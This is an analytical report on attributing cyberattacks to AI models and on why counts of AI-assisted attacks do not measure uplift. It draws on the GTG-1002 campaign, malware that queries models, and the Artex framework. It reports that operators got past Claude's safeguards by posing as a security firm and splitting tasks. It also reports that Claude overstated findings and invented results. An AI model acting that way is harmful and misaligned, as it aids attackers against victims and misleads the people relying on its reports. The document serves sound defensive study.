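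Claude's safeguards should have stopped this, but the operators got around them by telling Claude it was running a defensive test for a legitimate security firm, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Claude then scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found.

According to Anthropic, Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, such as approving the move from scanning a target to attacking it, or deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimated the share from the volume and pace of activity, which would not reveal how difficult each task was, so the small human share could still include essential work. For example, a model might do ninety of an operation's hundred tasks, while people do the other ten, which include picking a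 target worth spying on and building the system that lets the model run. Few attackers could manage without those people.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Someone who saw only Claude's summaries would have thought the campaign more successful than it was.

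Many security specialists were unconvinced. Their main complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces listed in the FBI's alerts, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints. BleepingComputer reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the complete lack of them. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Anthropic also had to correct its first account of the attack's speed, changing thousands of requests per second by Claude to thousands in total, often several per second. Outsiders could not have caught such an error, because only Anthropic had the logs.

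Tentler's objection looks weaker now than it did in 2025, given what models have since done in tests, although those tests involved newer models. The request for indicators was reasonable. File fingerprints might have been of little use, since the group relied on tools that thousands of legitimate testers also run, but a list of the addresses it attacked from would have let possible victims check whether they had been targeted. Guru and colleagues have since published more about the group's methods, and they write that Anthropic shares technical indicators with partners in government and industry. Anyone else still has to rely on Anthropic's account for most of what happened.

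### Anthropic's 832 accounts

A single campaign can't show what is typical. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published a broader study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity against ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Most of the activity was for the early stages of an attack. About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

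Several things could explain that gap. Attackers may not trust a model to make decisions inside a live network. They may use a different model for that part of the work, or Claude may refuse more often when a request is plainly about somebody else's system. Many attackers may never have got into a network. It is hard to tell from the logs which of these reasons apply, so the 6.5% is a poor guide to how good Claude is at lateral movement.

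Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the kind of attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. GTG-1002 scored 100. It had used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but some low-risk accounts had used more than 30. Guru and colleagues concluded that GTG-1002 stood out because it had got Claude to link the stages of an attack together, which a list of techniques would not have shown.

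They found that the share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They interpret this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise. Suppose that attackers don't change their behaviour, and that a thousand malicious accounts are active in each half of the year, 400 of them risky. In the first half, the company catches 75 of the risky accounts and 150 of the others, so a third of those it catches are risky. It then gets better at detecting risky behaviour. In the second half, it catches 190 risky accounts and again 150 others, so the risky share rises to 56%.

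That is probably not what happened. The accounts' requests also shifted a little from developing tools towards tasks that make sense only for someone already inside a network, such as listing its user accounts, but better detection of such tasks could produce that pattern too. Anthropic selected the 832 accounts from the larger set it had banned because it knew enough about what they had been doing, so attackers who asked a few vague questions and left are probably under-represented.

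### What no company's logs contain

Undetected accounts are the most obvious omission from published cases, and nobody knows how many there are. A careful attacker who asks for one harmless-looking function at a time is harder to spot than one who pastes in the address of a control server, so published cases probably make attackers look clumsier than they are.

Other attackers hide behind resellers. In May, Google described relay services that pool many accounts with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and share them among users. The AI company sees a confusing mix of requests from a relay service's account, some perhaps from people fixing their own websites. If the company bans the account, the service moves its users to another.

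Attackers can also split their work between providers, deliberately or because they prefer one model for writing code and another for translation. The exploit_agent system used several leading commercial models and others on the attacker's own machines. One company might have seen only requests to compare two versions of a program, which defenders routinely make. To see the whole attack, investigators would have needed to combine the logs of several competitors with records that only the attacker held.

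When attackers use an open-weight model, there may be no provider logs. ITPro reports that, in a campaign against American medical facilities, a group linked to China ran its own model on cloud systems it had broken into. The group didn't need an account with an AI company, so no company could have banned it.

This gap seemed tolerable when open-weight models were weak, but they have become much more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Its score was 90.5% before Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot made the model's files public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

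Running a large model requires expensive hardware, but attackers can rent it or steal access to it. ITPro describes an intruder who used a victim's cloud account to rent powerful AI processors at the victim's expense. One test score is not enough to tell how well Kimi would do against a company that was defending itself. But if a group like GTG-1002 switched to a model like Kimi, Anthropic would see only that the group had left. Anthropic would then find fewer dangerous accounts in its logs, even though the danger had not fallen.

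### Who gains from the story

Companies have commercial reasons to make attacks sound frightening. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) also promotes Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini to find and fix flaws. Hultquist said there that defenders would "have to embrace agentic defense", which Google sells. He also made a much less dramatic claim than the headline, that attackers were mostly exploiting known, unfixed problems faster and at greater scale.

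Critics suspected Anthropic of something similar, since a report that Claude did most of a spy agency's work also advertises Claude. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused people behind such reports of frightening the public so that governments would regulate open-weight models out of existence. Meta published open-weight models at the time, so he had an interest in the matter too.

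AI companies also have reasons to play attacks down. A company that admits its model helped criminals may lose customers or face a lawsuit. California's attorney general sued OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI disputes the claims. When Google reported the AI-developed zero-day in May, it said it didn't believe the attackers had used Gemini. It may well have been right, but it also had a reason to prefer that conclusion. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes Google as "straddling both sides", because it makes one of the models that attackers use and also sells protection against attacks.

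Companies with something to sell hold most of the evidence about how attackers use commercial models, so refusing to believe any of them would mean knowing almost nothing about that use. If Anthropic had not disclosed GTG-1002, the victims might have noticed an unusually fast intruder, but they would not have had the prompts.

Some statements deserve more trust than others. Anthropic's admission that Claude invented results made both the attack and the product look less impressive, so it is more credible than the claim that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Claims that somebody else can check also deserve more trust. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) explains that Google cited an August 2026 campaign against users of PaperCut, a print management program, as evidence of attackers using AI, and that the security company GreyNoise published its own account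 of the campaign.

Outside access to the logs would help more. An AI company could let AISI, or another body that can keep secrets, read the full record of a case and publish its own opinion of what the model did. Anthropic has taken a smaller step by contributing to the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches. But it gave Verizon its own analysis of the accounts, so readers still rely on Anthropic's judgement of which users were attackers and how much Claude helped them.

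## How investigators decide that an attack used AI

An investigator examining a break-in might find malicious code, server records and a long list of failed logins. Investigators usually can't see the attacker's prompts, so they have to infer from this other evidence whether the attacker used AI.

A sign of AI use is stronger evidence the less often it would appear in attacks that didn't use AI. Malware that connects to Gemini was built to do so, but tidy, well-explained code is much weaker evidence because some people write that way themselves. By this standard, the best evidence is provider logs that match an intrusion, followed in order by malware that calls a model while it runs, traces of a known agentic attack framework, stylistic signs in code or text, unusual speed, and the attacker's own claim. This ranking is rough, and a careful analysis of style can be better evidence than logs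 that were poorly matched.

### Provider logs that match an intrusion

An AI company's logs can show that someone asked a model for help with what looks like hacking. To connect those logs to a particular attack, investigators need evidence that also appears on the victim's systems. If a model wrote an unusual forty-line script and an intruder ran the same script on a hospital's server the next day, the match is strong evidence that the intruder used the model. Anthropic had this kind of match for GTG-1002 because Claude itself had sent the commands.

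Finding the same target in a user's AI queries and in an attack is weaker evidence than finding the same code in both. One group asked Gemini about particular email accounts and then sent phishing emails to all of them, which is convincing because the list was so specific. Questions about one large defence company would prove little, since many people ask about such companies.

Logs can also lead investigators to the wrong person. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, describes Amazon's finding that groups linked to China were stealing the keys that customers use to access AI models. The groups then used the models to search for more keys. An AI company that looked up the owner of a stolen key would find an innocent customer instead of the attacker.

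Attackers occasionally leave their own records where researchers can find them, and these can be almost as good as a provider's. In early February 2026, researchers found a misconfigured server that exposed an automated attack on FortiGate VPNs, devices that let staff connect to an office network remotely. According to Integrity360's *Cyber News Roundup February 27th 2026* (2026), the attackers had built both DeepSeek and Claude into the process.

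### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Some malware contains a prompt and the address of a model to send it to. An analyst who has the file can read both, so they don't have to guess from the style of the code whether AI was involved.

In June 2025, Google found APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government, using one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. The program appeared to be an image generator. While the victim typed requests for pictures, it prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate commands that would list details of the computer and copy documents. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

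PROMPTFLUX, which Google found the same month, was more ambitious but worked less well. Its author meant it to request new versions of its own code from Gemini so that antivirus software would no longer recognise it, and one variant was supposed to rewrite itself every hour. But in the samples Google examined, some features were unfinished and the author had disabled the function that updated the code. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet break into anything.

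A third program, HONESTCUE, turned up in September 2025. It sends Gemini a fixed prompt, receives code for the next stage of the attack and runs that code in memory, so investigators who search the disk afterwards won't find it. Google pointed out that the prompt is not malicious in itself, so anyone who saw it in a log without the malware would probably take it for an ordinary programming question.

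A model call in a file shows that the author wanted a model to do something, but not that the call ever worked or that anyone used the program against a victim. The model name in the file may not identify the exact model either. PROMPTFLUX requested the "latest" release of a small Gemini model, so the same file could have reached different models in different months.

Investigators also learn little about how much a model contributed from finding that an attack used one. PROMPTSTEAL's model wrote one-line commands that any competent system administrator could have written, and APT28 had been breaking into computers for about twenty years without such help. A model is more useful in PROMPTSPY, Android malware that Google described in May 2026. The malware sends Gemini a description of the screen and gets back instructions about where to tap. Phones differ in their menus and layouts, so a fixed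 list of taps would often fail. Even so, PROMPTSPY calls Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models.

### PromptLock and the missing criminals

In late August 2025, the Slovak security firm ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. As it ran, the program used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write scripts that searched, copied and encrypted a computer's files. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file to see whether antivirus products detect it. Many headlines focused on PromptLock being the first of its kind, but ESET said that it looked like a proof of concept and that it had not seen anyone use it in an attack.

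In early September, researchers at New York University explained that they had built PromptLock as a prototype for an academic paper. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it, and nothing in the file identified it as research. They also said it would not work outside their laboratory.

ESET correctly found that the file contained ransomware that called a model. Many readers wrongly assumed that a criminal had written it. Investigators can tell from a file what a program does, but they usually need other evidence, such as a victim, to show that an attacker has it.

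In November 2025, Google still included PromptLock in a table of five examples of AI-enabled malware it had detected that year, in a part of its report about attackers developing new AI capabilities. The entry calls PromptLock experimental and a proof of concept but doesn't mention that it came from a university, so readers could mistake it for an attacker's tool.

The same caution applies to HONESTCUE. Google suspected that one person or a small group of modest skill was behind it, partly because a single VirusTotal user had uploaded many slightly different versions, apparently to test them against antivirus products. A criminal would do this before an attack, but the researchers in New York did roughly the same thing.

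### Traces of Artex

Attackers who don't want to build their own software can download a framework. One such framework, Artex, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Within ten weeks, between 1,500 and 2,000 users had starred, or bookmarked, it. Its developer, who used the name Autumn-27, said it was for authorised security testing. The operator types a goal in ordinary language, and a set of AI agents turns it into commands and carries them out. Artex has no model of its own, so the operator must connect it to one, such as Claude, GPT, Kimi or DeepSeek.

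In *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, the FBI wrote that various attackers had been using Artex since at least August, and that in some intrusions they had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The victims included South Korean financial institutions, from which attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The developer removed Artex from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by then other people had copied it and a commercial version existed.

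On 5 December the FBI followed up with a public notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). US agencies now use "super intelligence" as a label for AI, as Constantin explained in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026). The term would mislead readers who took it literally, because the FBI had found that attackers mostly ran Artex on DeepSeek's fairly cheap Flash models.

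The December notice tells investigators to look for the word "artex" in file names or in the user agent, a label that a program sends to a website to identify itself, and for several accounts created within seconds. The word "artex" is the best of these signs, since a criminal who wrote every command by hand would have no reason to call the result "artex-auth-pentest".

But the name can be missing from a real Artex attack. The FBI warned that attackers may change the user agent after their initial reconnaissance, sometimes to a reassuring word like "authorized". They could also put "artex" on unrelated traffic, although it is hard to see what most criminals would gain. The notice also includes 102 internet addresses, which the FBI advised organisations to check before blocking because cloud companies reassign addresses. An address that an attacker used in October could belong to an unrelated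 business by December.

Traces of Artex also don't prove that a criminal was running it, because some penetration testers use it for the purpose its developer described. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises a story in The Hacker News, someone who searched internet scans from June to late November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels. The owners included researchers and professional testers. The security firm Censys had found just over 1,600 in early November, but it counted only panels exposed at about that time.

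Even a careful alert can leave readers unsure what happened. The FBI also described an attack on ConnectWise, whose software IT firms use to manage their customers' systems. In one version of the November alert, the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. In *FBI warning* (2026), a copy that the Kansas news site Hays Post published six days later, the attack resulted in "attempted sign-ins" to them. The FBI may have corrected the text in between. The same tool could have produced either result, but only access would show that it worked.

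#### The European Commission intrusion

The best-known attack that people attribute to Artex was on the European Commission, the EU's executive. Staff noticed the first signs on 22 October 2026. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the attack disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days.

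The Commission confirmed the attack on 19 November, after the news outlet POLITICO reported it. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" and said that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, but would not name the tool. POLITICO reported that CERT-EU, the team that handles security incidents for EU institutions, had identified the tool as Artex.

This is probably right, because CERT-EU had access to the affected systems and the Commission's description fits Artex. But outsiders are relying on the Commission's statement that the attackers used AI and a newspaper's report that they used Artex. Outsiders cannot tell whether CERT-EU found the program's name in a log or inferred it from the pattern of requests. Other agentic frameworks can produce similar patterns.

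The ten days of disruption are poor evidence of what the AI could do. The Commission caused some of the disruption by taking several services offline as a precaution. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The attackers may have wanted something nobody has noticed yet, or they may have got in and achieved little.

### Stylistic signs in code and text

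Investigators who have only the finished product can still look for habits of models that few people share. Google used this method on the zero-day that criminals had been planning to use in a mass attack. In May 2026, it reported that this was the first zero-day it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit was a script that got around two-factor authentication, the extra code that many services require after a password, on a popular web-based tool for managing computer systems. An attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google worked with the tool's maker to get the flaw fixed, and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

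The script was full of educational notes explaining what each part did, and had detailed help menus and textbook formatting. It also contained a made-up severity score. Security specialists rate flaws on a standard scale called CVSS, but a flaw normally has no official score if the software's maker doesn't know about it. AI models often make up plausible details when information is missing. A criminal could also invent a score, perhaps to impress his partners, but most wouldn't.

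Google had "high confidence" that the attackers used a model to help find and exploit the flaw, but it did not give a probability.

The stylistic signs are good evidence that a model wrote at least part of the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because someone can find a flaw unaided and then ask a chatbot to write the exploit. Google's argument that a model helped find the flaw rests on the type of flaw. The tool's developer had written an exception to the two-factor rule that contradicted the rule's purpose. Traditional scanning software looks for crashes and unsafe inputs and tends to miss such mistakes, while a model that can follow what the developer intended is more likely to notice them.

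That argument makes a scanner less likely, but the main alternative to a model is a person, and people who read code carefully have been finding contradictions like this for decades. Google may have had other evidence that it did not publish, and its conclusion may well be correct, but the published signs are better evidence that a model wrote the attack code than that a model discovered the flaw.

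Google linked two malicious programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, to Russian operations against Ukraine, and concluded that a model had written large amounts of harmless filler in both to hide the malicious part. CANFAIL's code included comments marking which blocks did nothing. LONGSTREAM contained 32 separate checks of whether the computer was observing daylight saving time. A human author adding filler would probably have written fewer checks, or at least deleted the comments.

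Text is harder to judge than code. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* states that 33% of the malicious emails the security firm observed in 2025 had more than 1,000 characters, "indicating probable LLM usage". A thousand characters is about 170 words, and fraudsters were already writing longer emails than that in the 1990s. If malicious emails became much longer after chatbots became popular, that would be some evidence of AI use overall, but an investigator can infer almost nothing about who wrote a single email from its length.

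### How much a stylistic match is worth

Suppose a firm builds a test for AI style that flags 80% of exploits that a model wrote and 10% of those that a person wrote. If the test flags an exploit from a recent attack, the probability that a model wrote it also depends on how common AI-written exploits are, so it is not necessarily 80%.

If 20% of exploits are AI-written, then models wrote 200 of every 1,000 and people wrote the other 800. The test flags 160 of the AI-written exploits and 80 of those written by people. Only 160 of the 240 flagged exploits, or 67%, are AI-written, so the firm wrongly attributes the other third to AI.

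If 60% of the exploits are AI-written, the same test flags 480 of the 600 written by models and 40 of the 400 written by people. Now 480 of the 520 flagged exploits, or 92%, are AI-written. The test is no better than before, and the flagged script could be identical, but the percentage has changed because the share of AI-written exploits has changed.

As the share of exploits written by AI rises, passing the test becomes weaker evidence that a person wrote the exploit. About 5% of unflagged exploits are AI-written when the overall share is 20%, and 25% are when it is 60%.

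| Share that models wrote | Flagged exploits that are AI-written | Unflagged exploits that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 60% | 92% | 25% |

Nobody knows what share of criminals' exploits are written by AI. The firm could try to estimate it from the number of exploits the test flags. With these error rates, the test would flag 24% of all exploits if the share were 20%, and 52% if it were 60%. But the firm would have to know the error rates, and measuring them would require a good collection of criminals' code whose authors it already knew. If the test really flagged 24% of human-written exploits instead of 10%, it would flag 24% of all exploits even if no attacker used AI, and the firm would wrongly estimate the share at 20%.

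Investigators can also easily count one sign several times. If models write 20% of exploits, a flag from the first test means a 67% chance that a model wrote the exploit. A flag from a second test with the same error rates raises that to 94%, provided the two tests' errors are independent. But if the first test looks for explanatory notes and the second for detailed help menus, a human programmer who writes tidy code might set off both. If the two tests always agreed, the second would add nothing and the chance would stay at 67%. Several of Google's signs in the May zero-day were aspects of neat presentation, so they may overlap in this way. The made-up severity score is more valuable because it reflects a different sort of habit.

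### Unusual speed

Investigators often suspect AI when an intruder moves very fast. Ankura's *Malware Activity* describes an attack that the security firm Sygnia classed as AI-assisted. A criminal went from first access to broad control of a large organisation's Amazon cloud systems in roughly 72 hours. Along the way, they stole data and shut down services to pressure the victim to pay. They used no zero-day or novel malware.

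Three days is quick for that much work, but an experienced team could do it without AI. Criminals were already fast before agentic frameworks became common. The security firm CrowdStrike found that in 2024 criminals took an average of 48 minutes to get from the first machine they entered to another, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. Ordinary scripts have long been able to send thousands of requests a minute.

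Quick adaptation is stronger evidence of AI use. When a website rejects a request, a simple script sends the same request again or moves to the next one on its list. A person reads the error message and tries something more sensible, perhaps a minute later. In its December notice, the FBI listed rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords among the common characteristics of AI agents. An intruder who responds sensibly to each error message within two seconds, all night, is probably not a person. A thorough programmer could have prepared responses to the most common errors in advance, so sensible responses to unusual errors are better evidence.

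People also suspect AI when unrelated events happen close together. The FBI issued its November alert during a run of failures in the United States, including a Microsoft 365 outage, an hours-long nationwide halt to flights and problems at large banks. Stanton reported in *What is ARTEX?* (2026) that no evidence had linked any of the failures to Artex, and officials had not said that any of them was a cyberattack.

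### The attacker's own claim

Criminals have reasons to exaggerate their use of AI. Exaggeration may frighten a victim into paying, and it helps to sell software to other criminals. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals, was advertised as an independent AI model but actually ran on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. The operators were reselling other companies' models, so anyone who believed the advertisement would have wrongly concluded that criminals had learned to train their own.

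Attackers also have reasons to hide their use of AI, such as keeping their accounts, so an attacker's silence about AI tells investigators little more than a boast about using it. Chat history found on a seized laptop is much stronger evidence, and police who have it hardly need the attacker's claim.

### What remains unknown when the answer is certain

Suppose that investigators know for sure that a model wrote an exploit. They can still know very little about the model's capability.

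Imagine two criminals. Marta has been finding flaws in web software for fifteen years. She spends a weekend reading a program's code, finds a contradiction in its login rules and writes a messy but working exploit. Before sending it to her partners, she asks a chatbot to tidy it up, and the chatbot adds help menus, explanatory notes and a made-up severity score. Jonas has never found a software flaw. He gives the same program to an AI agent, which produces an exploit while he is at lunch.

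Marta's and Jonas's scripts could be identical. In Marta's case, the model did what a competent secretary with some Python could have done. In Jonas's, it did the work of an expert. An investigator who has only the script cannot tell which case produced it, even though the two are very different evidence of AI capability.

The script may not identify the model either, because many models have been trained on similar code and write similarly. Google believed that the May zero-day did not involve Gemini, but that left every other model as a candidate, from the strongest commercial ones to a model the attacker ran at home. Artex lets its operator choose the model and change it halfway through an attack. The FBI learned that DeepSeek was the most common choice from evidence the victims did not have, an analysis of Artex installations that attackers controlled.

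The traces also don't show whether the attacker needed the help. The FBI wrote that Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" carry out complex operations against many targets. Investigators could check this claim about uplift only if they knew who the operators were and what they had managed before. Some were clearly not beginners. Greig reports that Microsoft blamed the ConnectWise attack on hackers backed by the Chinese state, who could presumably have attacked an IT company without Artex, though perhaps more slowly.

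### The uses that investigators miss

Investigators used to recognise many phishing emails by their bad grammar. As Google pointed out in February 2026, models have largely removed that clue, because an attacker can now write a polite, idiomatic email in a language they don't speak. The better a model writes, the less likely anyone is to record that an attacker used it, because its emails look like those of a person who writes well.

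Signs of AI use in code are also easy to remove. An attacker can delete the explanatory comments and rename a few things in five minutes, or ask the model to do it. Using AI to research a target leaves no trace on the victim's systems. Agentic frameworks, by contrast, make thousands of attempts, many of which fail and set off alarms. Martin reported that the NCSC's November post described them as noisy and easy to detect.

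To see how much this could distort the records, suppose that out of 100 attackers who use AI, 50 use it only to write phishing emails, 30 use it to edit code and 20 run a framework. Investigators recognise the AI in 2% of the phishing cases, 10% of the code cases and 90% of the framework cases. They would record one phishing case, three code cases and 18 framework cases. Frameworks would then account for 82% of the recorded cases, when the true figure is 20%.

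The recorded cases therefore make attackers' use of AI look more autonomous and much rarer than it is. Both errors could change quickly. The NCSC warned that frameworks may not stay noisy if their developers start to prioritise stealth. Investigators could then record fewer AI-assisted attacks even as attackers use AI more.

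## Why counts of AI-assisted attacks do not measure uplift

Even if investigators recognised AI in every attack that used it, their count wouldn't measure how much AI had helped. The count would cover only the attacks that took place, and uplift also depends on what would have happened without the model.

### The missing half of the comparison

For one attacker and one target, uplift is a subtraction:

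Uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

P stands for probability. If a criminal has a 5% chance of breaking into a particular hospital's network with a model and a 1% chance without one, the uplift is four percentage points. The attacker and the hospital have to be the same in both terms, because otherwise the difference might only mean that one hospital had better security than another.

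When an attacker uses AI, no log or seized laptop can record how the same attack would have gone without it. Threat reports therefore almost never include the success rate without AI. The success rate with AI is also hard to estimate, because it requires a count of failed attacks, and hardly anyone investigates those.

Comparing attackers who use AI with attackers who don't would not reliably measure uplift either, because the two groups may differ in skill. Suppose that the users break into 8% of their targets and the non-users into 4%, a difference of four percentage points. If skilled attackers were the first to adopt AI, they might have managed 8% without it, and the uplift would be zero. If beginners were the first, they might have managed only 1% without it, and the uplift would be seven points. Researchers can avoid this problem in a trial by randomly choosing who receives a model,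 but analysts can't do this with criminals, who decide for themselves whether to use AI.

An attacker without AI can also get help elsewhere. In 2024, Japanese police arrested a 25-year-old man with no IT background who had used chatbots to write ransomware. He almost certainly couldn't have written it unaided, and real cases seldom give clearer evidence of how an attacker would have fared without AI. He could still have rented ready-made ransomware, as many criminals do. The chatbots greatly improved his chance of writing ransomware but may have done much less to improve his chance of extorting money.

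### Skill, speed, scale and cost

The subtraction works best for uplift in skill, where a model helps an attacker get into a target they otherwise couldn't. Without a model, Dorn, the invented criminal from earlier, tries forty firms a month and gets into two, a success rate of 5%. If he gets into three of the same forty with a model's help, his rate rises to 7.5%, and the average uplift is 2.5 percentage points per firm.

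Now suppose that the model makes him no better at breaking in but lets him try 400 firms a month. He still succeeds 5% of the time, so the uplift per attempt is zero, yet he breaks into twenty firms instead of two. We have to compare break-ins per month to measure this uplift in scale.

Speed matters most to an attacker when the defender fixes flaws quickly. Suppose a firm installs a security fix five days after its release, and an attacker needs a week from the release to write an exploit for the flaw. The attacker will be too late. A model that cuts the week to a day gives him four days to get in. If the firm usually takes three months to install fixes, the same model saves him some work but hardly changes his chance of success.

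Lower costs change which targets are worth attacking. Suppose an attempt on a small firm takes £600 of an attacker's time and has a 5% chance of earning him £10,000. He would lose an average of £100 per attempt, so he leaves small firms alone. If a model cuts his cost to £20, he makes an average profit of £480 per attempt. His chance of success per attempt is still 5%, but thousands of small firms that weren't worth attacking before now are.

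A report that attackers have gained no new skills from AI could therefore be correct even in a year when the number of victims rises tenfold.

### From 10,000 attempts to five recorded cases

A simple model shows how attacks turn into a published count:

Recorded cases = attempts × share using AI × success rate × share detected × share recognised as AI-assisted

In an invented month, attackers make 10,000 attempts and use AI in 10% of them, which is 1,000. They succeed in 5% of those, so there are 50 AI-assisted break-ins. The victims discover half of them, or 25. Investigators recognise that AI was involved in 20% of the 25, so the record contains five cases:

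10,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 5

The next month, an agency publishes a list of signs of AI use, and investigators recognise AI in 60% of the cases they examine, which raises the recorded count to 15. A newspaper could accurately report that known AI-assisted break-ins had tripled, even though the attackers had done exactly what they did the month before, with the same models.

The record would also triple if attackers made 30,000 attempts, if they used AI in 30% of them, or if their success rate rose to 15%. Only the higher success rate could mean that a model had made individual attempts more effective, but it could equally mean that the victims had become careless. Someone who sees only the counts of five and fifteen cannot tell these explanations apart.

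The model does not include the success rate without AI. The 1,000 AI-assisted attempts led to 50 break-ins, and the table shows what the uplift would be at different success rates without AI.

| Success rate without AI | Break-ins without AI | Uplift per attempt | Recorded AI-assisted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 points | 5 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 points | 5 |
| 5% | 50 | 0 points | 5 |
| 6% | 60 | −1 point | 5 |

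The last row is plausible. Claude gave the GTG-1002 operators passwords that didn't work, and an attacker who trusts false information from a model could do worse with the model than without it.

The terms also affect one another. Martin (2026) writes in *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* that staff at several British incident response firms were turning clients away because demand had surged. A firm that can investigate only 25 break-ins a month will report on about 25 whether there were 30 or 300. A large enough rise in attacks could therefore reduce the share that investigators recognise as AI-assisted, and the record would understate the rise.

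### The "marked rise" of autumn 2026

In its post of 24 November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the tools gave typical attackers no new capability, but it also described an uplift. These statements can be consistent if the uplift was in speed, scale and cost rather than skill. According to Martin, the agency credited agentic frameworks with working faster than human attackers who lacked them, searching exhaustively, learning instantly from failures and costing little to run at scale. An attacker could gain all of these advantages while using only techniques that a competent person could carry out by hand.

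The NCSC's example was a forgotten login key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which a framework can find in minutes. A human attacker could also have found the key, but few would have had the patience to search so many places for it. The organisation that forgot the key may have become much more likely to suffer a break-in this year.

The NCSC's statement is only about typical attackers. A framework might still give a lot of new skill to a teenager who has never broken into anything, so the statement is compatible with the FBI's warning that people with little expertise could use Artex.

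The NCSC at least made the right kind of comparison, between attackers with the frameworks and attackers without them. But these were presumably different people attacking different organisations. An experienced incident handler can learn from such cases that the frameworks are fast and thorough, but it is much harder to learn how many of the break-ins would have happened without them.

Under the counting model, the rise itself has several possible explanations. Attackers probably used AI in a larger share of attempts, since Artex had become publicly available only in July. They may also have made more attempts, because the frameworks are cheap to run. Detection probably improved as well, since a victim is more likely to notice the frameworks' thousands of failed requests than one careful intruder.

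Investigators could have come to recognise a larger share of AI-assisted attacks even if they had learned nothing new. Suppose they recognise AI in 80% of cases where the attacker ran a framework and in 5% of cases where the attacker only consulted a chatbot. If frameworks account for a fifth of AI-assisted cases, investigators recognise 20% of all such cases. If attackers switch until frameworks account for just under three quarters, investigators recognise 60%, so the number of recorded cases triples even if the number of attacks stays the same.

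Investigators were also learning what to look for. The FBI's alert of 13 November and the European Commission's confirmation six days later gave security teams across Europe a reason to search their records. The NCSC wrote that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents that resulted from these frameworks, so somebody had already identified the tools. The rise in use was probably real, but the phrase "marked rise" doesn't give its size, and it would be a mistake to treat the rise as a measure of how much the models had improved.

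#### Record patching without a matching rise in attacks

Three weeks before that post, officials described what looked like the opposite situation. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. But experts had still not seen what Martin called a "corresponding rise in exploitation", although the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had warned in June that AI could transform cyber operations within months.

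The number of fixes mostly measures what defenders do. It rises when researchers find more flaws, and AI has helped them find many. It also depends on what counts as a vulnerability. Since 2024, the Linux kernel project has given an official vulnerability number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, because it is hard to predict which kernel bugs an attacker could use. The count therefore includes some bugs that can't be used to break into a server.

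More fixes could lead to more or fewer attacks. Each fix closes a hole for those who install it, but attackers can also use it to find the same hole in the systems of those who don't. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, was worried about the second effect. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reported his warning that organisations should prepare for a surge of urgent updates, with a higher risk of widespread exploitation.

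The statements of 3 and 24 November can both be accurate. If attackers replace their old scripts with agentic frameworks, AI-assisted attacks rise while the total stays the same. Attackers can also get in without exploiting software flaws, and the frameworks search for forgotten keys and exposed services too. And because the number of fixes is breaking records, attacks could have risen noticeably without rising enough to count as "corresponding".

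### What the annual review's totals count

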